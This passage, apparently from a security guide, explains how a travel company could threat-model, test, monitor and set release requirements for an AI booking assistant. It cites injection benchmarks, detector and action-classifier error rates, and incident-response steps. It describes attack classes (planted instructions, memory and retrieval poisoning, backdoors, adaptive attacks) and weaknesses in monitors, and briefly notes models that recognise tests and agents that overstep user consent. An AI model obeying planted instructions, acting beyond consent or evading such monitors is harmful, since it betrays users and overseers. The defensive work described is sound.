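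Gray Swan had also mislabelled some runs in the earlier coding tests as "without thinking", when a change in a default setting had caused them to use thinking. Readers of the July card could not have known this. After the correction, Opus 5's attack success rate without thinking was 3.61%, compared with 0.41% in July.

A fallback that guards against one danger can create a weakness against another. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1, and 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks, actually succeeded against a fallback model. Mowshowitz wants users to be able to turn the fallback off and have the task fail instead. Anthropic found that fallbacks made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, where one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs that fell back and four in 5,471 that did not. But five successes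 are too few to detect anything except a very large difference, so the coding and browser results, which contain more successes, are better evidence.

The travel company should therefore record which model actually answered in each test, because an attack's success depends on that model rather than the one the company advertises. The same problem could arise from the company's own engineering, for example if the assistant switches to a cheaper model when demand is high.

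### Comparing developers

Gray Swan's benchmark offers the easiest comparison between developers, because one company runs the same scenarios on many models. According to Anthropic, in July an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. In September, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate overall, at 1.0%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest among other companies' models, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

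These gaps are probably too large to result only from differences in how the models were tested, but the exact ratios are less reliable. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. It tested other companies' models through the public services, which may include such protections. If they do, the comparison favours Anthropic's rivals and understates Anthropic's lead.

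Another difference works against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had been a target in the competition that supplied the July attacks, so Anthropic warns that its result isn't directly comparable. Models also didn't always face the same tasks. In September, Gray Swan did not test the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 on computer use, where Fable 5.1 was weakest (4.1% after 15 attempts, against 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools). If Qwen also struggles with computer use, the omission makes its overall result look better.

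Figures from developers' own tests are even harder to compare. A rate from OpenAI or Google may be based on a different attacker, number of attempts, definition of success or set of safeguards. A benchmark may also change between editions while keeping its name, as Gray Swan's did within two months. Before comparing two percentages, the travel company should check that all of these match. If they don't, it can learn more by running both models on its own hotel pages, with its own tools and the same attacks.

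The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced in September that Opus 5.5 was more resistant to injection than Opus 5. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, had also improved.

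### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

In the July card, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal", because OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never go away completely. Mowshowitz wrote in September that prompt injection was "approaching solved", after Fable 5.1 also had an attack success rate of zero on the browser test with auto mode.

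A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that attackers could break a fraction q of all scenarios like these within ten attempts. The chance of seeing no success in 129 randomly chosen scenarios is then

$$(1 - q)^{129}.$$

If the true rate, q, were above about 2.3%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 2.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation.

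Ten attempts at one scenario are much alike, as the computer-use results showed, so they provide far less information than ten separate scenarios. The 1,290 attempts therefore don't justify a bound ten times lower. A tester would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks to support a claim that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is breakable.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic chose the 129 environments, so they are not a random sample of the attacks that will appear on the web next year. If the July test used the same stock of attacks as the September one, nobody had designed them to defeat auto mode. No statistical method can estimate from these results how Opus 5 would do against an attacker who spent a month looking for a way round auto mode.

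Anthropic describes the results more cautiously than the headlines do. It says preventing prompt injection remains one of its highest priorities, and reports that attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 had no safeguards. Mowshowitz warns that defenders could lose their lead at any time, and that even a 0.1% failure rate will produce failures if an attacker tries a thousand times.

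Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives another reason for caution. It reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Digital Matters explains that text fetched by a tool is labelled as coming from elsewhere, whereas pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, so the model has to work out from the words alone which parts are the user's. Digital Matters found no published figure for how much worse Opus 5.5 is at resisting these instructions.

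This matters to the travel company because its customers will paste in emails from hotels. A browser test would never reveal the problem, however many scenarios it contained. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has made it rare for known browser attacks to succeed in its own products when auto mode is on, a large improvement on a few months earlier. It does not settle whether new attacks will work, whether the same model is safe in someone else's product, or whether the NCSC is right that the weakness may never go away entirely.

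### What the safeguards cost in legitimate work

An assistant that refused to read any web page would have an attack success rate of zero. A test plan therefore also needs to measure the share of legitimate tasks that the safeguards block or spoil. Anthropic's injection tables for Opus 5 don't include this figure, so readers can't tell from them how much useful work auto mode blocked to reach a rate of zero.

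A filter's false positive rate matters a lot because malicious pages are so rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in every million. Suppose a filter catches all eight but also wrongly blocks 1% of clean pages. For every million pages, it would block eight malicious pages and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the assistant reads ten pages for each request and the filter's mistakes are independent, nearly one request in ten would lose at least one harmless page.

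Losing a page may be a small nuisance when the assistant is comparing 20 hotels, but it is a serious fault if the page is the user's own booking confirmation. Wrongly blocking a cancellation could cost the user money. The company should therefore count spoiled tasks as well as blocked pages, and record which kinds of task suffer. Its tests should also include legitimate content that looks suspicious, such as an email in which a hotel tells the guest to fill in a form before arrival.

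The test should measure attack success and convenience at the same filter settings. If the company measures attacks with the filter at its strictest and convenience with the filter relaxed, it will get two good results that the product can't achieve at the same time. It can measure both at several filter settings, plot one against the other, and decide how much lost work to accept for a given reduction in successful attacks. The people who approve the launch decide separately where to set the pass mark.

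### A test for every attack class

The injection tests in these system cards cover only planted instructions. The travel company needs a separate test for each class in its threat model, each paired with a legitimate task.

| Attack class | What the test does | What counts as a failure | Legitimate task to test with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Places them in web pages, emails and pasted text, counting each route separately | The assistant does what the stranger asked | Following check-in steps at the user's request |
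| Misleading pages | Swaps a true page for a false one and leaves everything else the same | An unsuitable hotel enters the top three, or the answer repeats a false fact | Recommending a good hotel that advertises heavily |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Adds passages to a copy of the index, including on questions with few sources | The service retrieves the passage, or the passage changes the answer | Accepting a genuine correction to an old page |
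| Poisoned memory | Runs several sessions, with the attack present only in the first | The assistant saves, recalls or acts on the false note | Remembering a real change of preference |
| Poisoned training data | Swaps the names of similar hotels or chains | The model keeps favouring the same name | Preferring a hotel that really is better |
| Data theft and forged actions | Assumes that an injection has already worked | Private data leaves, or an unapproved action takes effect | Sending a hotel the guest's name and dates |
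| Wasted resources | Serves very long pages and pages that never finish loading | The task exceeds its limit on time or cost | Reading long but genuine booking conditions |

The company can test for data theft without a clever injection by replacing the model with a simple program that requests every forbidden action in turn, such as opening an address that contains the user's bank details or paying twice the approved price. If the limits outside the model work, they will block each request. This is more dependable than waiting for an attack to get through, because a model that refuses most injections leaves those limits almost untested. The test is also easy enough to repeat whenever someone changes a tool.

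Approval prompts need to be tested with people. The company could ask volunteers to make a series of ordinary bookings, then show them one with the wrong hotel or price and see how many notice. The wrong booking should come after many normal ones, because volunteers who expect a trick will look harder than real customers do. The company should use no real money and should tell the volunteers about the wrong booking afterwards.

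Tests for misleading pages are the least developed. *SafeGEO*, the shopping study by Wen and colleagues, comes closest to what the travel company needs because it compares a truthful page with a misleading one, but it left out the search stage, which the company would have to add. A tester also needs to know whether a page's claims are true, which is easy to check for a telephone number but hard for a claim that guests find a hotel quiet. The company could start with hotels whose details it has checked and invent a few others for which it controls every source, but it would still have no reliable test for subtle exaggerations about real hotels.

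To test memory, the company could start from *MemoryDojo* and *MemHarmBench*, though both are so new that there is little experience with them. It should report separately how often the system saves, recalls and acts on a false note. The test also needs to include ordinary sessions between saving and recall, because months of real use may keep a note from being recalled or bring it back in a context the testers didn't foresee.

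Swapping hotel names can reveal a general bias from training data, but not a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know, and running more of the ordinary tests won't help much. The company should record the backdoor as an untested risk instead of leaving the row blank, so nobody later mistakes a missing result for a good one.

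## Monitoring a service after launch

Some risks will still be untested when the travel assistant launches, including a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Monitoring means collecting and checking evidence of how the service behaves with real users. It gives the company a chance to notice attacks that its testers didn't think of.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives several reasons why tests before launch fall short. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. A model can respond differently to the same input, and some models have been able to tell a test from ordinary use.

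Monitoring can also show that the threat model is out of date. The travel company listed eight paths by which data enters or leaves the assistant's context. If the logs contain text that arrived by another path, perhaps because the email provider has started adding calendar invitations, the list is incomplete, even if nobody has used that path in an attack yet.

### What the log must contain

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. For the travel assistant, a useful log would contain the following:

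| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received, with its source and the time | Whether a page, email or saved note contained the attack |
| The notes loaded from memory, and the session that wrote each one | Whether the attack began in an earlier session |
| The model that answered, and the versions of the prompt and safeguards | Whether a fallback or a recent change played a part |
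| Every tool call with its exact values, including blocked calls | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| The user's request, the wording of any approval prompt, and the credential used | Whose authority the assistant was using |

The company should save the text its extractor produced from each page, since that is what the model received. The web address alone is not enough to recover that text, because pages change and some sites use cloaking, which shows different content to different visitors.

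The hardest thing to reconstruct is whose instruction the assistant acted on. The log can show that a user asked for a hotel and that the assistant then paid for one, but not which sentence in the context led to the payment. An investigator could rerun the session in a sandbox with and without the suspect page, repeating each version several times because the model's behaviour varies.

A log this complete would contain bank letters, travel dates and password-reset links, so the threat model must cover the log as an asset. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners are unsure how to review logs without invading users' privacy. They also cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its user.

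The company can limit the damage by keeping some records longer than others. It might keep public web pages in full for several months but store only a message number and a hash for each email, unless an alert marks the session for investigation. The company can use the hash to confirm that a message still in the mailbox is the one the assistant read, but can't use it to recover a deleted message. The record of where a saved note came from should last as long as the note. ETSI also requires operators to tell users how their data is used and stored, for example whether employees review it.

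### A thousand false alarms for eight attacks

Suppose a detector screens every page the assistant reads, catching 99% of injections and wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean pages. At the rate found in Common Crawl, a million pages would include about eight with injections. The detector would probably catch all eight, but it would also flag about 1,000 clean pages. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take 84 hours.

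The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If r is the share of pages with injections, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}.$$

Here the precision is about 0.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about eight in a million, less than a hundredth of its current value.

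The phrases that Khodayari and colleagues searched for matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 contained confirmed injections, so only about nine in every million pages searched were false matches. Searching only for known English wording kept that number low, but it could miss injections worded differently, so the confirmed rate of eight pages per million is a lower bound.

The rate of injections in the assistant's own traffic could be higher, because attackers can aim pages at popular searches, or lower, if the assistant mostly visits a few large booking sites. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, the same detector would produce about 990 real alerts and 999 false ones per million pages. The company therefore needs to estimate the rate in its own traffic before it can predict how useful a detector will be.

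For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected suspicious pages that a browser agent had read in live use over about a year. An AI classifier had flagged some of the pages, and others contained stock phrases. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 1.09 million pages. They asked three models to judge each page twice and kept those with at least four votes out of six. Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed, so about 19 in 20 suspicious pages failed the stricter check. The share of all pages that contain injections can't be read from this figure, because every page in the collection was already under suspicion.

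False alarms interrupt legitimate work and can reduce trust in the safeguard, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 harmless pages may dismiss the next one too quickly.

### Google's three-stage filter

Checking pages in stages, starting with the test that uses the fewest resources, can reduce the reviewers' work. In its search of Common Crawl, Google first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. It then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether the passage fitted the rest of the document. Finally, people reviewed the results.

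Most of the first matches were harmless because they came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The later stages took the surrounding text into account, so they could recognise the quoted attacks as examples.

The travel company could use a similar filter on its live traffic. If a second check dismissed 95% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept the eight real ones, reviewers would have 58 pages to read. In practice, the second check would also dismiss some real injections.

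If the first stage misses an injection, the later stages never receive it. Reading a random sample of unflagged pages is a poor way to find these misses, because at eight injections per million pages, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The company would learn more by regularly having the live assistant read harmless test pages with hidden instructions, then checking how many the monitor flagged.

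### Checking pages and checking actions

A detector can examine either the content coming in or the actions the assistant proposes. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models as detectors of injections in incoming content, along with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model they had trained for the job. The test used 9,175 pairs of pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. The table shows some results for detectors reading the page's code. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

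| Detector | Clean pages wrongly flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | about 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | about 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | about 2.4% |

Even BrowseSafe-Guard's rate would mean about 13,500 false alarms per million pages. When it read Markdown, a simplified text format, instead of page code, it wrongly flagged 7.40% of clean pages. These rates may overstate false alarms in ordinary browsing, because the clean pages were versions of pages that had attracted injections. But BrowseSafe-Guard had trained on pages from the same collection, which probably helped it.

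Detectors often do worse on unfamiliar material. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that, on data like its training data, scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The same detector flagged about a third of harmless security-related text from public sources. Better training examples can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe typically flagged 98% of harmless text that resembled an injection. Training on closely matched clean examples cut this to 11% in applications the probe had already seen.

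Setting a detector's sensitivity is also harder in a live service than in a study. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) acknowledges setting its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same clean examples it used for evaluation, which favours the detectors. The travel company would have to choose a threshold in advance and then see how it performed on new traffic.

A separate check for injections is worthwhile even if it uses the same model as the assistant. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection in Chen and colleagues' trials, the same model had flagged that injection in a separate detection test. A model that recognises an injection when asked to look for one can evidently still follow it while working on something else.

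Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's proposed actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the pages the agent read or the agent's explanations, so text on a malicious page can't influence it directly. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check that reasons step by step reviews whatever the first one flags.

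On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first check wrongly flagged 8.5%, but the two together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. Adding the second check also raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. The two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The travel assistant's classifier could make the same mistake if a user wrote "sort out my Lisbon trip" and the assistant cancelled an existing booking.

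The false-alarm rates for pages and actions come from different tests, so they don't show which kind of detector is more accurate. But an assistant reads far more pages than it takes risky actions. If 100,000 requests led to a million page views and 20,000 payments or cancellations, then at the published rates BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 13,500 false alarms and the action classifier about 80.

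Checking an agent's actions can stop the model's own mistakes as well as attacks, but it doesn't identify the page that caused a bad action. Screening pages can identify the source before any harm occurs. The company needs both but can respond to their alerts differently. Anthropic's page probe adds a warning to the agent's context, while its action classifier blocks the action and lets the agent try a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and alerts a person to take over.

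Users are not a dependable replacement for the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. Their catch rate fell as sessions went on, to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

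The log should also include failed attacks. Chen and colleagues found that injections from real websites initially succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks. After software revised them over up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the agent. Similar failures will appear in the travel company's log if an attacker practises on its own assistant, which could give the company an early warning, but not if the attacker practises elsewhere on the same model.

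Injection detectors miss misleading pages, so the company could track complaints, refunds and how often the assistant recommends each hotel, and investigate sudden rises. A hotel may become popular for good reasons, so a rise in recommendations is only a cue to check the sources behind them.

### How Google updates its Workspace defences

In April 2026, Gavish described how Google keeps improving the defences for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. To find new attacks, Google has its own specialists simulate attackers, uses automated systems to generate and refine attacks, rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws, and has staff follow publicly disclosed attacks. Some outside researchers also test features before release at live hacking events.

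Every new vulnerability goes into a central catalogue. Staff reproduce it, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. Software then generates variants of the attack for training and testing.

Google's quickest fixes are changes to a central set of rules on user confirmations, web addresses and the combinations of tools that Gemini may use. Google can also block a known piece of text while it works on a broader fix. Retraining its detectors takes longer. Google also trains Gemini itself to disregard planted instructions. Attackers can easily evade a block on specific text by rewording the attack, so the travel company should treat such a block as temporary and keep the catalogue entry open until it has a better fix.

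To measure a new defence, Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence turned on and then off. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the results is due to the defence. The test covers only variants of attacks that Google already knows about. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no figures.

Anthropic used a stricter test when it improved its action classifier with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After the improvements, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company that retests only the attacks it has just addressed would not notice such losses.

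### Outside reports and incident response

The travel company is much smaller than Google, so it will depend more on outsiders to find flaws. ETSI requires operators to publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, so the company should accept both at one address. It should also accept reports that show a dangerous path without a complete attack. OpenAI declined such a report about its browser.

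ETSI also requires operators to create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were often unclear about what to do after detecting an anomaly. Suppose the travel company discovers that a hotel's page has made its assistant send booking references to a stranger. It could respond as follows:

1. Withdraw the ability involved. The company turns off outgoing requests to unfamiliar sites for all users but leaves basic hotel searches running if they are safe.
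2. Cancel credentials that the attacker may have obtained, such as access tokens for mailboxes and payment authorisations. Turning off the assistant does not stop an attacker from using a stolen token elsewhere.
3. Save the evidence, then clear the affected memory. Staff copy the relevant logs and notes before quarantining or deleting anything, and check whether later sessions used those notes.
4. Find everyone affected. Staff search the logs for the same text, including copies at other addresses, and for requests to the stranger's site.
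5. Tell users what happened, which data the stranger may have, and what they need to do. The company should also help them correct any bookings.
6. Restore a version known to be safe, repeat the attack in a sandbox, and turn the ability back on only after the fix has worked.

The first two steps are urgent, so the company should take them without waiting to fully understand the attack. Someone must have the authority to turn off payments at any hour, even though this will inconvenience customers. The company should practise the plan before launch and measure how long it takes to withdraw each ability. Practice may also reveal that the only way to stop one tool is to shut down the whole assistant.

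### When to reopen the threat model

ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling when they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model. The travel company should review its threat model after any of these changes.

| Event | What may have changed | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | The harm that a hijacked assistant can do | Data flows, access limits and tests of forbidden actions |
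| A new model, including a new fallback | Resistance to each kind of attack | All attack tests and their matching legitimate tasks |
| A new content source, such as social media | Who can write to the assistant and how they can hide text | The list of attackers, and the detector's error rates |
| A new language or country | How well detectors and reviewers understand the content | Tests with pages and injections in different languages |
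| A newly published attack | The evidence for a class the company had left out | The lists of included and excluded classes |
| A changed safeguard or approval setting | Which actions go ahead without a check | Tests of the whole service at the new setting |
| An incident, a near miss or an unexplained change in alerts | The company's assumptions about attackers or defences | The part of the threat model that failed to predict it |

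Language deserves a separate row because an injection can be in a different language from the page around it. In 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' pairs of injections and pages, the two had no language in common, most often because an English injection was on a page in another language.

Some events that should trigger a review happen outside the company, such as a provider replacing a model or a researcher publishing an attack on a similar product. The company should ask its model provider for advance notice of changes and a chance to test them, and make one person responsible for following new research. It should also schedule regular reviews, because small changes can accumulate without any one of them seeming important enough to trigger a review.

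## Turning a threat model into release requirements

A threat model protects users only if someone can delay a launch because of it. A release requirement is a condition that a service must meet before its makers launch it or give it a new ability. "The assistant must be safe against prompt injection" is too vague to be a release requirement, because nobody could tell whether the assistant had met it.

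### From a threat to a signature

A usable requirement connects a threat to a safeguard, a test of that safeguard, a pass mark, a signal to monitor after launch and a person responsible. The last step is for a named person to accept the residual risk.

One threat is forged payments, where text on a hotel's page makes the travel assistant pay for something the user didn't want. The safeguard is a payment authorisation that works for only one hotel, up to a set amount. To test it, staff replace the model with a program that tries to pay other hotels, pay too much and pay twice. The safeguard passes if none of these payments goes through.

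After launch, the company monitors the number of refused payments, because a rise could mean that someone is hijacking the assistant but failing to get payments through. The head of payments is responsible for keeping the limit working and can switch payments off. A hijacked assistant could still propose a bad hotel at a plausible price, and the user could approve it. The chief executive accepts that risk in a written statement that expires on a set date.

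The head of payments should not sign the acceptance, because they would be judging their own work. The expiry date forces the company to look at the risk again even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Why the model's score is not enough

A release requirement that covers only the model can block a well-protected service or allow a weak one. In Anthropic's July browser tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on its own but very well with auto mode on, so a strict limit on the model's own attack success rate would have ruled out a product that resisted nearly every attack. A model with an excellent score can also be part of a weak service, for example if the service passes some requests to an older model or saves a hotel's claims as the user's preferences.

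The company still needs the model's own score, to choose between models and to avoid relying on a single layer. For an attack that has to get past both layers,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model obeys}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{model obeys}).$$

The company should test its safeguards on attacks that have already succeeded against the model, because the safeguards may miss more of these than of attacks in general. Suppose the model follows 1% of attacks and the safeguards miss 1% of attacks in general. Multiplying the two rates gives harm once in 10,000 attacks, but only if the attacks that succeed against the model are no more likely than others to get past the safeguards. If the same careful wording defeats both, the rate could be close to one in 100.

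ETSI's standard divides testing similarly. Developers must test whatever they release, and operators must test the system with the developer's support before deploying it. Both must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Under these rules, the travel company could not offer its provider's system card in place of its own tests.

### The travel assistant's requirements

The table covers the full assistant, with email, memory and payments. "Published" means the number in the pass mark comes from a published result, though nobody has published it as a launch condition. "Judgement" means the company has to choose the mark itself.

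| Attack class | Main safeguard | Test | Pass mark | Signal after launch | Responsible | Residual risk to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Page screening and an action classifier | Known and adaptive attacks in pages, emails and pasted text | Published: no success in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each | Flagged pages and blocked actions | Head of security | Attacks unlike any in the test |
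| Misleading pages | A checked directory of phone numbers, and evidence listed before hotels are ranked | True pages swapped for false ones | Judgement: no false phone number, and unsuitable hotels in the top three at most twice as often as with true pages | Complaints, and sudden rises in a hotel's recommendations | Head of search | Subtle exaggeration about real hotels |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Source records and dated copies of the index | Passages planted in a copy of the index | Judgement: staff remove every planted passage within an hour of a report | Answers that depend on one new source | Head of search | Bad answers given before anyone reports them |
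| Poisoned memory | Preferences saved only from the user's own words | Several sessions, with the attack only in the first | Judgement: no preference saved from outside text in 300 runs | Notes that trace back to a page or an email | Head of engineering | Pasted text that passes for the user's words |
| Poisoned training data | Limits on actions, and questions to the provider about its data | Names of similar hotels swapped | Published: no name favoured by more than three percentage points | Drift in which chains the assistant recommends | Head of data | A backdoor with an unknown trigger |
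| Data theft and forged actions | Fixed limits on payments and outgoing requests | A program that requests every forbidden action | Judgement: none gets through | Refused payments and requests | Head of payments | Users who approve a bad action |
| Wasted resources | Caps on time, steps and cost | Oversized pages and pages that never finish loading | Judgement: no task exceeds its cap | Tasks stopped at the cap | Head of engineering | Long but genuine pages that go unread |

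Even the marks based on published results involve some choice. The mark for planted instructions is the result Opus 5 achieved with auto mode, but even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable. The three-point mark for hotel names is roughly the most bias that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model after clean training. Measuring a preference that precisely takes about 1,070 comparisons for each pair of names.

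The choice of 300 memory runs is a judgement about how much certainty is enough. If none of the 300 fails and the runs are reasonably independent, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

The travel assistant might well fail the test for misleading pages. In Wen and colleagues' shopping trials, even with the best defence, one model promoted the unsuitable product nearly five times as often with a misleading page as with a truthful one. Those trials left out the search stage, so the travel assistant could do better. If it fails, the company could launch a plain comparison of hotels, with sources, instead of a ranked recommendation.

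After months of work, the company will be under pressure to relax its pass marks, so it should write them down before it runs the tests. Anyone who wants to change one afterwards should have to persuade the person who signs for the residual risk.

Each row also needs a minimum score on the matching legitimate tasks. A reasonable starting point might be to let the safeguards spoil no more than one legitimate task in 50. That figure is a judgement too, and the company should set a stricter limit for cancellations and other tasks where a wrong refusal costs the user money.

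### From summaries to email to payments

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests judging the potential harm of an injection by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant only summarises public pages, the attacker can do little more than spoil an answer and perhaps waste some computing time. If it can also read email or make payments, the attacker could read the user's mailbox or spend the user's money.

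The pass mark should tighten accordingly. Suppose the assistant reads N pages a year, a share r of them contain an injection aimed at a particular ability, and the company will tolerate H harmful actions a year. The highest acceptable rate of successful attacks per malicious page is then

$$p = \frac{H}{N r}.$$

If the assistant reads 10 million pages a year, Khodayari and colleagues' rate of eight injections per million pages implies that 80 of them would be malicious. To keep harmful actions to one a year, the assistant could follow the injected instructions on no more than 1.25% of those 80 pages. The company could support a claim that the assistant meets this limit by running about 240 test scenarios with no successful attack.

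Payments would attract more attackers. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection aimed at the card, the assistant would meet 10,000 a year, and the acceptable rate would fall to 0.01%. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 test scenarios with no successful attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

For payments, the company cannot rely on a measured rate of successful attacks. It needs a limit that holds even if the model follows the instructions on every malicious page, such as an authorisation that only allows it to pay one approved hotel up to one approved price.

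| New ability | Worst case if the assistant is hijacked | What the company must add before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising public pages | A false or useless answer | Tests for planted instructions, misleading pages, poisoned sources and wasted resources |
| Reading email | Private letters and password-reset links leave the mailbox | A filter that passes on only booking details, fixed limits on outgoing requests, and tests with hostile emails |
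| Paying | Money goes to the wrong hotel | A capped authorisation, an approval screen the assistant can't operate, and a practised way to switch payments off |

Saved notes can arrive at any of these stages, and the memory requirement applies from the day they do.

Each step also requires revisiting the earlier ones. A hidden instruction that could only spoil a summary in the first version could be used to steal a bank letter in the second, even with the same page and model. A scenario in the joint guidance described below shows how a company can miss this. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

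### Official guidance and law

Few of the official documents on AI security bind a company like this one.

| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents, April 2026 | Advice |
| UK Code of Practice, January 2025 | Voluntary |
| ETSI standard, December 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it |
| NIST's work on agents, 2026 | Drafts, plans and voluntary practices |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but only for high-risk systems and not yet in application |

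*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most direct advice. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NSA (2026), which announced it on 30 April. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

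For launches, they recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. Organisations should set out who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

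Under a strict reading of this advice, the travel company could launch summaries and probably nothing else, because a mailbox is sensitive and a payment is hard to reverse. But the agencies also describe approval steps for high-impact actions, so they must expect agents to take some.

The agencies warn that gaps in existing evaluations make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Many evaluations give results that can change with small differences in wording, and they only partly reflect real use. This weakens the case for any numerical pass mark, including those in the travel company's table, and strengthens the case for fixed limits, which the company can check without predicting what the model will do.

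The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles. Many of its provisions use the word "shall", which can mislead because the Code is voluntary. The Code defines "shall" as marking one of its own requirements, and a company that ignores the Code breaks no law by doing so. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives worked examples for uses such as chatbots and fraud detection, and allows companies to meet the provisions in other ways. It leaves it to standards bodies to decide how to verify conformity.

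ETSI built its standard on the Code and kept most of the wording. Several provisions correspond to parts of a release requirement. Operators have to choose controls in line with their tolerance for risk and give the system only the permissions it needs. If a company relies on human oversight to control a risk, it has to build and verify technical measures that make the oversight work, so an untested approval button would not be enough. ETSI also recommends independent security testers and a way to restore a known good state.

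The standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. When developers find a threat they can't resolve, they have to tell operators, who have to tell users. If the travel company accepts such a risk, it has to tell customers in plain words that a hotel's page might manipulate the assistant, and what they should check before approving a payment.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this deadline put no duty on companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no associated directive or regulation. A customer could still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

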